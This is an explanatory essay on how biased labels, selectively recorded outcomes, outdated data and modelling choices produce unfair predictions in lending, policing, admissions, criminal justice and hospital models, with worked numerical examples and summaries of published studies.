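Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, suggest that the models may instead have lacked some fact that mattered for the job and was correlated with gender, so that the word "women's" served as a stand-in for it. Something similar seems to have happened in their study of 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They trained a model on admissions officers' scores, which ranged from 4 to 20. The model rated an application about 0.6 points higher on average when the researchers edited it to look like a woman's, though with a wide margin of error. The officers themselves showed no significant preference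 once the researchers accounted for what the officers were looking for. So a penalty for one sex can appear even when the labels are fair.

Isley and colleagues then made the labels unfair, adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting the same from women's. They left gender out of the variables, but a separate model could still tell men's and women's applications apart with an AUC of 99.6%. For this kind of distortion, they derived how much higher the model would rate the male version of an application than the female version:

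advantage of the male version = advantage with fair labels + 2b × d.

Here d is how much switching to the male version raises the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. The labels of the two sexes have moved 2b points apart, and the model reproduces this difference to the extent that it can detect gender. In these applications d was 0.91, so when b is 2.5, men go from a disadvantage of 0.6 points to an advantage of nearly 4. At that level, almost no women remained in the top 20% of applicants, and the average true score in the top 20% also fell.

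### Why ordinary tests miss a faulty label

Developers test a model on records that they held back from training, and those records have the same fault as the training data. In the example of the two equally sick groups, the model predicts 22% for group A and 14% for group B. The test records show the same rates, so the model is perfectly calibrated to them. But the true rate is 20% in both groups, so the model overestimates group A's risk by 2 percentage points and underestimates group B's by 6.

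Such a test can count against a fairer model. Suppose the groups are the same size and the variables reveal nothing about group membership. The model then predicts 18% for everybody, which treats the groups equally. But according to the records, its predictions are 4 points too low for group A and 4 points too high for group B. A developer might correct this by adding group membership as a variable, which would change the predictions to 22% for group A and 14% for group B. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) warns more generally that fitting a faulty label more closely for each group can create unfairness in the outcome that matters.

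If the hospital knew how often its records were wrong in each group, it could turn the formula around:

true rate = (recorded rate − f)/(s − f).

This gives 20% for both groups. Some methods, such as those in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), adjust training for error rates that differ between groups, but the faulty records alone are not enough to estimate those rates. A recorded rate of 14% fits a group in which 20% are ill and doctors record half of them equally as well as one in which about 11% are ill and doctors record 90% of them.

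To find the fault, someone has to decide what the model should predict and measure that separately. Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses and laboratory results. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) took a similar approach to software that labels X-rays as free of disease, comparing its predictions with hospital records such as patients' length of stay. The separate measurement doesn't have to cover everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared cost and chronic conditions as labels using only 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

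The second measurement can be faulty too. Mhasawade and colleagues considered a measurement that results from the true outcome, as a diagnosis results from an illness, and that relates to the true outcome in the same way in every group. If people with equal scores differ by group on this measurement, they also differ by group in the true outcome. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that their true outcomes are the same, because a noisy measurement can hide a difference.

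A count of chronic conditions may also be inaccurate, because doctors can't diagnose patients they don't see. The Black patients in the hospital study averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for White patients. But if doctors missed more illness among Black patients, the real gap in health was larger than the one the researchers found. In other fields, a second measure of the outcome may be much harder to get. Police data record arrests rather than crimes, and a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

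## What happens when past decisions determine what gets recorded?

A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether a defendant misses a hearing only if a judge releases them. Amsterdam trained a fraud model on its past welfare investigations, so it had outcomes only for people its staff had chosen to investigate. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because they exist only for people who received a certain decision.

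Most of the outcomes are often missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 applications to LendingClub, an American online lender. The data include outcomes for 53,367 loans, 16% of which ended in default, but none for the 337,277 applications that LendingClub rejected. The default rate for all applications could therefore be anywhere from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have, and the records alone cannot narrow that range.

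### Why approved applicants are a misleading sample

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan. In each group, 200 are strong applicants with a 5% risk of default, and the other 800 have a 20% risk. Loan officers can spot the strong applicants in an interview but don't write down what they notice. They approve everyone in group A but only the 200 strong applicants in group B.

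| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would default | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) |
| Approved applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Defaults on record | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

Because the officers held group B to a higher standard, the group looks much safer in the records than it is. If the bank trains a model on these records and then lends to everyone in group B, it will expect 50 defaults and get 170.

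Better notes would solve only part of the problem. The model could then distinguish strong applicants from ordinary ones, but it would have no data on ordinary borrowers from group B. Its predictions for them would rely on the assumption that they repay as often as ordinary borrowers from group A. That assumption is true here, but it can be badly wrong when the same variable means different things in different groups. If the bank has never approved anyone from a group, any default rate from 0% to 100% for that group fits the records, yet the model will still score its members using only other people's repayment records.

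Selective labels also make some disparities impossible to measure. If the bank refuses everyone its model flags as a likely defaulter, it never learns which of them would have repaid, so it can't compare the groups' false positive rates. It can still compare their approval rates, which don't depend on outcomes. But *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns against judging the other disparities from accepted applicants alone.

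Retraining on new borrowers may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a model accepts only people with x = 1, all of whom have good outcomes. Each retraining favours the largest weight on x that the model allows, regardless of what outcomes the rejected people would have had. In lending, *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) finds that a bank that never lends below its threshold can end up setting that threshold too high and approving too few people from minority groups.

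### Estimating the missing outcomes

In some courts, cases go to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges hear similar cases. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses this to test algorithms with a method called contraction. Suppose two judges hear 100 cases each. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 miss a hearing. The algorithm picks out the 20 defendants it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers count the missed hearings among the remaining 70. If there are 8, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge while releasing the same number of people. Every outcome needed for the comparison is on record because the lenient judge released all 90.

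The method works only if the judges' cases are comparable. It also can't show what would happen if the algorithm released any of the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues relied on the same kind of differences between judges in a 2018 study of bail decisions in New York.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated what would happen if a judge released everyone. Suppose 12% of released defendants miss a hearing when judges release 60% of defendants, and 16% do when judges release 80%. A straight line through those figures gives 20% when judges release everyone, but the trend might change above the most lenient judge's release rate, where there are no data. Using New York City records, the researchers found that an algorithm recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often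 than for equally risky Black defendants. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out when comparing decision-makers gives a model's exact error rate and when it gives only a range.

A bank can measure risk more directly by lending to some people it would normally refuse. If it lent to 100 of the 800 ordinary applicants in group B, chosen at random, about 20 would default, and the bank would know the default rate among the 800 to within about 8 percentage points. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration* limits the losses from these defaults by setting a floor below which the bank never lends and controlling how often it experiments above the floor. The bank still doesn't learn whether people below the floor would repay. A court would find it harder to justify releasing defendants it considers dangerous in order to learn from them.

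The easiest remedy is to guess the missing outcomes, which lenders call reject inference. A simple version assigns each rejected applicant the default rate of similar approved ones. This works if the file contains everything that influenced both the decision and repayment. It fails in the example above because the bank approved only the strong applicants from group B, so it would assign their 5% default risk to the 800 it rejected.

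*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) tested a more careful method that labels only some of the rejected applicants. On artificial data where approval depended only on recorded variables, the method recovered 22% to 36% of the performance lost by training on accepted applicants alone. This gain is useful, but most of the loss remained even under these favourable conditions.

Real data are harder to correct. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examined 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults. It concluded that the data could not identify what an earlier correction was meant to correct. It also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while the share of actual positives that the model detects collapses. Accuracy is a poor guide when defaults are rare. At the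 German bank, a model that never predicted default would classify about 96% of the borrowers correctly but miss all 169 defaulters.

Another standard repair is to reweight the approved cases. If the bank approves one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each approved applicant counts ten times. This doesn't work if the bank approves none of them, because there are no cases to reweight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything relevant. They suggest using experts' judgements where the experts consistently agree. This could help when the experts are right, but it would also turn any prejudice they share into labels.

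### How patrols can create their own evidence

A bank knows which applicants it rejected, so it knows which outcomes are missing from its data. Police records don't show which crimes went unnoticed, so a street can appear to have no crime because police don't patrol it. This matters for predictive policing, in which software uses past records to forecast where crime will happen and police use the forecast to decide where to patrol.

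Suppose two districts have equal crime, but by chance the records contain six incidents from district A and four from district B. The police therefore send their only officer to A on 60% of days. The officer records crime only where they are, so on average about 60% of the new records also come from A. Retraining on these records doesn't correct the mistake. After 1,000 more incidents, there seems to be solid evidence that A has more crime, even though the imbalance began by chance.

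*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Every day, somebody draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in.

When crime is equal in both districts, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level. That level follows a beta distribution, a probability distribution between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With six red balls and four black ones, there is only about a 20% chance that A's share of patrols ends up within 5 percentage points of the correct 50%. With one of each, every split is equally likely, including those that send nearly all patrols to one district.

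If crime differs even slightly, the loop runs away. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. If p is the share of patrols sent to A, then

A's share of new incidents = 0.10p / (0.10p + 0.11(1 − p)).

With equal patrols this gives 47.6%, which is A's correct share of crime. But if the police then cut A's share of patrols to 47.6%, A's share of new incidents falls to 45.2%, and the next adjustment lowers it again. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run all patrols go to B.

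This proof assumes that every record comes from a patrol. Crimes reported by residents don't depend on where the officer went that day, so including them weakens the loop. If reports are accurate and count as much as discoveries, the model's formula gives A a long-run share of 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. The error grows with the weight on discovered crime and with the difference between the districts. Ensign and colleagues note that such differences are also the reason to use predictive policing.

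Their correction discards discovered incidents in proportion to patrols. If A gets 90% of patrols, the police drop 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. If the districts have equal crime, A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9, which are equal. The correction requires some patrols in every district, just as a bank needs to make some loans in every group. It also assumes that an officer's discoveries reflect the true crime rate. If drug dealing is easier to spot in one district because it happens on the street, the correction doesn't remove the resulting error.

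### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested these worries using drug crime records from Oakland, California, and the published algorithm of PredPol, a major vendor of predictive policing software. They chose drug crime because health surveys provided a separate estimate of drug use. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

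Using the police records, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, even though estimated drug use was about the same in all these groups. This disparity came from the old records, without any feedback. Lum and Isaac then simulated a feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent patrols, a figure they assumed rather than measured in Oakland. Predicted crime in those places rose further and further above predicted crime elsewhere.

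Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the argument applies to any crime that police record more completely in some neighbourhoods than in others, and that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same records. In *Human in the Loop* (2018), Isaac adds that a PredPol lobbyist's emails to the San Francisco police had listed drug crime among the company's predictions.

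Ensign and colleagues tested their correction on the same Oakland data. The two areas with the most records started with 609 and 379 incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols shared between them. It received all of them under the uncorrected urn model and close to the right share under the corrected one. Filtering PredPol's input in the same way also brought its predictions near the correct level, although they remained noisy.

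### Evidence from real policing

Police records can reflect where police choose to enforce the law, even when no software is involved. Isaac describes how New York's police began to focus on minor offences in the 1990s and moved marijuana enforcement from transit and tourist areas towards public housing. Arrests for having marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Such arrests by the housing police rose from none to 3,769, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. A model trained on the later records would have placed marijuana use in very different areas from one trained on the earlier records, even if people's habits had barely changed.

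*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports the main field evidence against a racial effect. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol. Officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received daily maps of 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. They were assigned at random to get a map drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst. Over 510 test days, the racial and ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's maps and the analysts' maps. The algorithm's boxes had about twice as many arrests, but they also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%).

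The trial is good evidence that the algorithm did not make the racial mix of arrests much worse than the analysts did. It can't show that either was fair, because no division spread its patrols evenly for comparison. It was also a poor test for a feedback loop, because patrols from both kinds of map took place in the same divisions, so any effect on later crime records could have influenced both maps. The algorithm also used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars rather than arrests, and the urn model predicts a weaker loop for reports. Brantingham and colleagues say there may be reason for pessimism if the software uses arrests or crimes that police have more discretion to pursue.

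Even residents' reports depend partly, though weakly, on policing. Isaac cites a 1998 study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more police officers per person was associated with a 1.54% rise in the reporting rate for household thefts. Reporting can also be unequal from the start. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts that reported less crime received fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rates.

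Independent studies of deployed software are scarce, partly because companies have not released their raw data, as The Markup (2021) noted in its analysis of PredPol's actual predictions. Predictions can show which neighbourhoods the software selects, but to establish a feedback loop, researchers would also need to know where officers went and how that changed later records.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with ordinary hot spots policing, which uses simpler statistics to send officers to places with high recorded crime. Both produced feedback loops, so a city that gives up the software but keeps sending patrols to its old hot spots may still have one. The predictive systems were more accurate and less biased on average, but their bias grew faster, so they might do worse over a longer period. When trained on all crime records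 from 2018 and 2019, PredPol's method and one of the simpler ones on average sent a larger share of officers to White neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

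## What happens when the data are out of date?

Even complete and accurate records describe the time when they were collected. A bank that trains a model on loans from 2019 and still uses it in 2026 is assuming that borrowers behave as they did seven years ago. When the population a model scores differs from the one it learned from, researchers call the difference distribution shift. There are three main kinds, and only some require a new model.

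### Three ways the world can change

Suppose that when the bank trained its model, 5% of borrowers with a steady job defaulted, and 20% of those without one.

The mix of applicants may change. If the share of applicants without a steady job rises from 20% to 50%, the overall default rate rises from 8% to 12.5%, but each applicant's score is as accurate as before. The bank can keep its model if the old records included enough people without steady jobs.

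The base rate can also change. In a recession, the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) might double for everyone, raising risks of 5% and 20% to 9.5% and 33%. The old scores would all be too low, but the applicants would still be in the right order, so the bank could correct the model by doubling everyone's odds, without retraining it.

A variable that no longer means what it used to is harder to deal with. If many well-paid people go freelance, the risk for applicants without a steady job might fall from 20% to 8%, while the risk for the others stays at 5%. Shifting all the scores far enough to match the first change would also lower the others' predicted risk to 1.8%. The bank has to retrain the model on newer loans so that it learns how much a steady job matters now.

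Shifting all the scores works exactly if defaulters and good payers each look the same on file as they used to, and only their proportions have changed. If p is the base rate, then

new odds = old odds × [new p/(1 − new p)] ÷ [old p/(1 − old p)].

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) looked for these changes in LendingClub's data in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*. They trained models on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. According to the formula, a loan with a 10% risk in 2013 would have a 15% risk in 2016, and a 30% risk would become 41%.

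The old models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, and models trained on 2016 loans did little better. A single shift of all the scores removed most of the mismatch. So the lender needed to correct its scores but had little to gain from retraining. But the researchers calculated the shift from the 2016 default rate, which nobody could have known when the lender made those loans. Their method could also have missed a subtle change in what the variables meant. When they added artificial changes of this kind to the data, it detected only the larger ones.

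### When one group changes faster than another

A single shift isn't enough if the base rate rises in one group but not in another. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what happens to the usual measures of disparity in this case. They assume that within each group, the records of people with the outcome look the same as before, and so do the records of people without it.

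Suppose a model catches 80% of defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of good payers in both group A and group B. The default rate is 10% in each group until a factory closure raises it to 30% in group B.

| | Both groups before | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of people flagged | 17% | 17% | 31% |
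| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 47% | 77% |

The error rates are still equal, so an audit that checks only those would find no problem. But the bank now flags almost twice as large a share of group B as of group A. Asiaee and Aryan proved that when the groups' base rates change, a useful model that flagged equal shares of both groups will stop doing so unless the changes offset each other. In this example, both base rates would have to change by the same number of percentage points.

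The scores also become wrong for group B. An applicant from that group with a score of 10% now has a 30% risk. If the bank shifts everyone's scores so that 10% becomes 20%, it will overestimate the risk for group A and still underestimate it for group B. It may then refuse people in group A who would repay and lend to people in group B who can't repay.

### The Chicago cohorts

In Chicago, both the base rate and the meaning of the variables changed. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, used data on 1,057 people from a study that had followed Chicago children since the mid-1990s. They trained models on people born from 1979 to 1988 to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. One model used six risk factors: sex, race, self-control,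 family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. Another could draw on 35 variables.

The researchers checked calibration by fitting a line relating actual arrests to predicted risk. A slope of 1 means the predictions are right on average, and a slope of 0.5 means arrests are half as common as predicted.

| | Six variables | 35 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, older cohort | 0.97 | 0.99 |
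| Slope, younger cohort | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction for the younger cohort | 89% | 56% |
| AUC, older cohort | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUC, younger cohort | 0.669 | 0.712 |

In the younger cohort, people with a 40% predicted risk under the six-variable model had an actual risk of about 21%. A developer who looked only at AUC could have missed this, especially with the larger model, whose AUC barely fell.

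The old and new models also rated different people as high-risk. Montana and colleagues trained new models on the younger cohort, then compared the quarter of that cohort that the old and new models rated riskiest. On average, only 53% of the people in one group were also in the other, with a range of 44% to 64% across eight comparisons. When different types of model were all trained on the older cohort, their high-risk groups overlapped by 65% to 98%, so the choice of method doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Small samples might explain part of it, because two models trained on different groups of a few hundred people would disagree somewhat even if nothing had changed between the cohorts.

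The old models overpredicted arrest in every racial group.

| Younger cohort | White and other | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, six variables | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Overprediction | 122% | 67% | 104% |
| Slope, 35 variables | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Overprediction | 79% | 43% | 61% |

Relative to actual risk, the error was smallest for Black participants, but it could still be larger for them in percentage points if their predicted risks were higher. With the six-variable slopes, a Black participant with a predicted risk of 60% had an actual risk of 36%, a difference of 24 points. For a White participant with a predicted risk of 30%, the difference was about 17 points.

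Lowering all the scores would not have been enough, because some traits predicted arrest differently in the two cohorts. Being male and having low self-control were each about as predictive of arrest in the younger cohort as in the older one. But having a first-generation immigrant as a caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older cohort and a higher risk in the younger. Having a single caregiver was a much stronger predictor in the younger cohort.

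Differences in childhood don't seem to explain the fall in arrests. Using the same data, *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (Neil, Sampson and Nagin, 2021) estimated that 88% of the younger cohort and 74% of the older one belonged to a group with almost no arrests. Adjusting for sex, race, immigrant background, self-control and family poverty increased the difference between the cohorts. An earlier analysis, which Montana and colleagues cite, attributed the fall about equally to changes in criminal behaviour and in police enforcement. So the old models failed to predict changes in policing as well as changes in young people's behaviour.

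The error may be larger or smaller in other places. The sample is small, especially within each racial group, and comes from one city, where the main types of arrest fell by at least two-thirds. If arrests had risen, the old models would probably have predicted too few. The study also covers the general population, while courts score people who have already been arrested. When the models used arrests at age 17 or 18 to help predict arrests from 19 to 24, they still overpredicted, but by less, with slopes of 0.60 and 0.74.

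### Bail tools that outlive a reform

Real tools can stay in use for as long as the widest age gap in the Chicago study. Montana and colleagues note that until 2020, New York City predicted missed court hearings with a tool that was developed in 2003 and had not been updated.

A court can also make its own tool out of date by reforming its procedures. The legal scholars John Logan Koepke and David Robinson warned of this in *Danger Ahead* (2018), when many American courts were adopting risk scores as part of bail reform. Some reforms, such as text-message reminders, help people get to their hearings. A tool trained on cases from before the reform doesn't reflect this effect, so it may overestimate the risk that people will miss their hearings. Koepke and Robinson called the results "zombie predictions".

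Suppose a court detains defendants whose predicted risk of missing a hearing is above 25%, and a tool trained before the court began sending reminders puts one defendant's risk at 30%. If reminders prevent a third of missed hearings, the true risk is now 20%, but the court still detains the defendant and so never discovers the mistake. If reminders help poorer defendants most, the tool overestimates their risk the most.

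Koepke and Robinson were predicting a problem, and its severity depends on how well the reforms work. If reminders help all defendants about equally, lowering the scores would mostly be enough, but if they help some defendants much more than others, the tool needs new data.

### Evidence from hospitals

In the largest study of how disparities change as a model ages, *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues used records of 1.7 million operations at hospitals for US veterans. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then tracked the models' performance until 2023. The models did not include race as a variable.

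The pneumonia model's false positive rate rose for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. The readmission model also became less accurate overall, but the gap between Black and White patients stayed about the same, so an ageing model does not always harm one group more than another.

A gap between groups can also narrow because a model gets worse for one of them. The pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, which narrowed the calibration gap. Meanwhile, the gap in accuracy grew.

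Evidence from credit is more limited. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that racial gaps in a model's decisions varied between about 1 and 3 percentage points from year to year, and changed most in a simulated recession. The use of simulation makes this weak evidence about real lenders.

### The costs of updating

Montana and colleagues recommend frequent updates, but the newest records are often incomplete. Davis and colleagues left out operations from the last three months of 2023 because they needed time to see what happened to the patients. In Chicago, records of arrests up to age 24 for people born in the mid-1990s were not complete until about 2020, when the people turning 17 had been born around 2003.

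A bank can create a new disparity if it uses loans before their outcomes are known. Suppose 12% of borrowers in each group default within three years, with a third of the defaults in each year. All of group A's loans are three years old, but half of group B's are only one year old because the bank recently began lending to more people in that group. If the bank counts every loan not yet in default as repaid, it will record a default rate of 12% for group A and 8% for group B. If it leaves out the newer loans, it loses half its data on group B.

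Asiaee and Aryan estimate each group's new base rate from the variables of recent applicants, without waiting to see who defaults. Their method assumes that defaulters' records still look like those of past defaulters, and good payers' records like those of past good payers. In Chicago, where variables had changed their meaning, a method like this could have given the wrong answer.

Recent data may also contain too few people from small groups. Davis and colleagues compared only Black and White patients because the other racial groups were too small to follow every quarter. Native American and Alaska Native patients had 11,396 operations from 2014 to 2023, or about 290 per quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, that would mean about three deaths per quarter. Using several years of data would give more cases, but older ones. Montana and colleagues suggest using both but giving recent cases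 more weight, though they say the best way to do this still needs testing.

Even with plenty of fresh data, an update may help some groups more than others. Davis and colleagues also tested versions of their models that they recalibrated whenever performance across all patients declined. For readmission, this returned the gap in accuracy between men and women to about its original size. For pneumonia, it improved accuracy for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap between them. It also improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women, so in later years that gap was larger than it was without updates. Men had ten times as many operations as women, so they had far more influence on a correction designed to work on average. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* similarly found that adjusting all scores by the same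 rule improved calibration overall but increased the differences between groups.

Full retraining can also go wrong if the latest trend has just ended. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, officials estimate home values for property tax every three years. They have long overvalued cheaper homes relative to their sale prices, so the owners of those homes pay more than their share. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) found that a machine-learning system introduced by the county cut this disparity by about half in Chicago in 2021 but had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs in 2023.

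House prices explain much of the difference. In the southern suburbs, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest neighbourhoods from 2017 to 2022 and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive ones. While the county still used its 2017 values, these uneven increases removed almost a fifth of the disparity. The new model was then trained on sales from the boom, but prices stalled in 2023 in the neighbourhoods where they had risen fastest, so its values there were too high from the start. Liu recommends checking for disparities when prices in different parts of the market begin to diverge, instead of at fixed intervals.

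It can be hard to tell whether an update reduced a disparity. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) give an example in which the old model catches 50% of true positives in both groups, while the new one catches 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the update created a gap of 5 percentage points. An audit tests both models on 500 true positives from one group and 2,000 from the other. By chance, the old model will usually do slightly better on one group or the other. Because the audit counts a gap in either direction as positive, these chance differences don't cancel out, and the old model appears to have a gap of about 2 points on average. The audit will therefore tend to report that the update widened the gap by only 3 points. Repeating the audit every quarter and averaging the results doesn't correct this error.

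An audit's conclusions also depend on how its margin of error is calculated. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 simulated audits and calculated the margin of error in two standard ways from the same data. One method produced 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and left the rest undecided. The other produced 376 correct conclusions but 43 wrong ones, including 13 false findings that disparity had fallen. Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting results for each group separately, because an update can shrink a gap just by making the model worse for the group it used to serve better.

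## Can the model add discrimination that is not in the data?

Missing people, wrong labels, one-sided records and old records are all faults in the data, and some prominent researchers think the data explain the whole problem. In June 2020, people shared an image in which a program that sharpens blurry photographs had turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied on Twitter that such systems are biased when their data are biased. He wrote that the same program, trained on faces from Senegal, would make everyone look African.

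*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes a case in which nothing was wrong with the data. For the 2020–21 school year, school boards around Toronto assigned pupils to online classrooms in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers for the classrooms at the end of the alphabet. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait two more weeks for classes to start. The surnames were already correct, but assigning pupils in random order would have spread the delay evenly. The example shows that a rule can produce a disparity from accurate records, though it doesn't refute LeCun's claim about machine learning, because no program learned from past cases.

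Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”*, argues that developers' choices about a model's design and how long to train it affect who bears the errors. Hooker also gives a practical reason to look beyond the data. To repair data by resampling or reweighting, a team must know in advance which characteristic is causing the problem and have everyone's protected attributes and proxy variables. Changing the model may help without this information, though the team still needs to know people's groups in the test data to see whether the change worked.

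In *Is algorithmic bias a data problem?*, the philosopher Kino Zhao (2026) challenges the usual view that algorithmic bias comes from the data. Philosophers who study data largely reject the idea that data have essential features that every analysis preserves. For example, a bank could use a set of loan files to refuse risky borrowers, and a charity could use the same files to find people who need debt advice. Yet people who blame the data often assume that social bias passes easily through any analysis, even when developers try to remove it. Zhao sees a tension between these two positions.

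Bias often persists, and proxy variables are a fairly common reason, as in the applications to the public policy programme, where a model could still detect gender. But this explanation depends on the particular records and on whether the model can pick up the pattern. So whether a bias passes from the data to the decisions needs to be tested, ideally by keeping the records fixed and changing only the model.

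### Same records, different models

The bank in the earlier example had 900 borrowers from group A and 100 from group B, and x = 1 was associated with repayment in group A and with default in group B. This time, the bank tells the model which group each borrower belongs to. The model is a logistic regression, a standard method that gives each variable a fixed number of points and adds them up to get a score.

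| Model trained on the same 1,000 records | Right for group A | Right for group B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85% | 30% | 79.5% |
| The same, with extra points for being in group B and having x = 1 | 85% | 70% | 83.5% |

The first model includes group membership as an input but does no better than a model without it. Group membership can only raise or lower all of group B's scores together. The model must still give x = 1 the same points in both groups, so the larger group determines whether those points count for or against an applicant. The extra term lets x count differently in group B. Any flaws in the records are the same in both rows, so the difference of 40 percentage points comes from the model.

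Now suppose group B makes up only 1% of borrowers. Dropping the extra term then lowers overall accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points, but accuracy for group B still falls from 70% to 30%. Something similar can happen when developers compress a neural network to run on a phone. One common method, pruning, deletes the connections that seem to matter least, but the network may need some of them for rare cases. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned networks trained to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but errors rose disproportionately for groups with few examples in the training data.

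Protecting privacy can have the same effect. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single person from the finished model. The usual way to train a network with it is to cap how far any one record can push the model in a training step, then add random noise to the total. Both steps harm small groups more. Suppose nine typical records each push the model by 1 in one direction, while one unusual record, which the model gets badly wrong, pushes by 9 in the other. These balance, but with a cap of 1, the typical records outweigh the unusual one by 9 to 1. The effect of noise is like that of adding a random error of 10 to each group's count of defaults, which would change the default rate by about 1 percentage point in a group of 900, but by 10 points in a group of 100.

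Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) tested this on real networks in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. A network that classified faces by sex was less accurate on Black faces than on white ones, and training it with differential privacy widened the gap.

Hooker also counts training length among the choices that can affect under-represented groups. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the records and group B 10%, and a model has to learn one number for each group, such as its average income, starting from zero. If progress is proportional to a group's share of the records, each round might close 9% of the remaining gap for group A and 1% for group B. After 50 rounds, the model's figure for group A is within 1% of the right answer, but its figure for group B is still 60% too low. After 500 rounds, both are within 1%. Developers often stop when overall accuracy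 levels off, partly to keep the model from memorising accidents in the data, and by then it may have learned much less about the smaller group.

A model can also exaggerate a pattern in the data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Jieyu Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied software that describes what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but the trained model identified only 16% of cooks as men.

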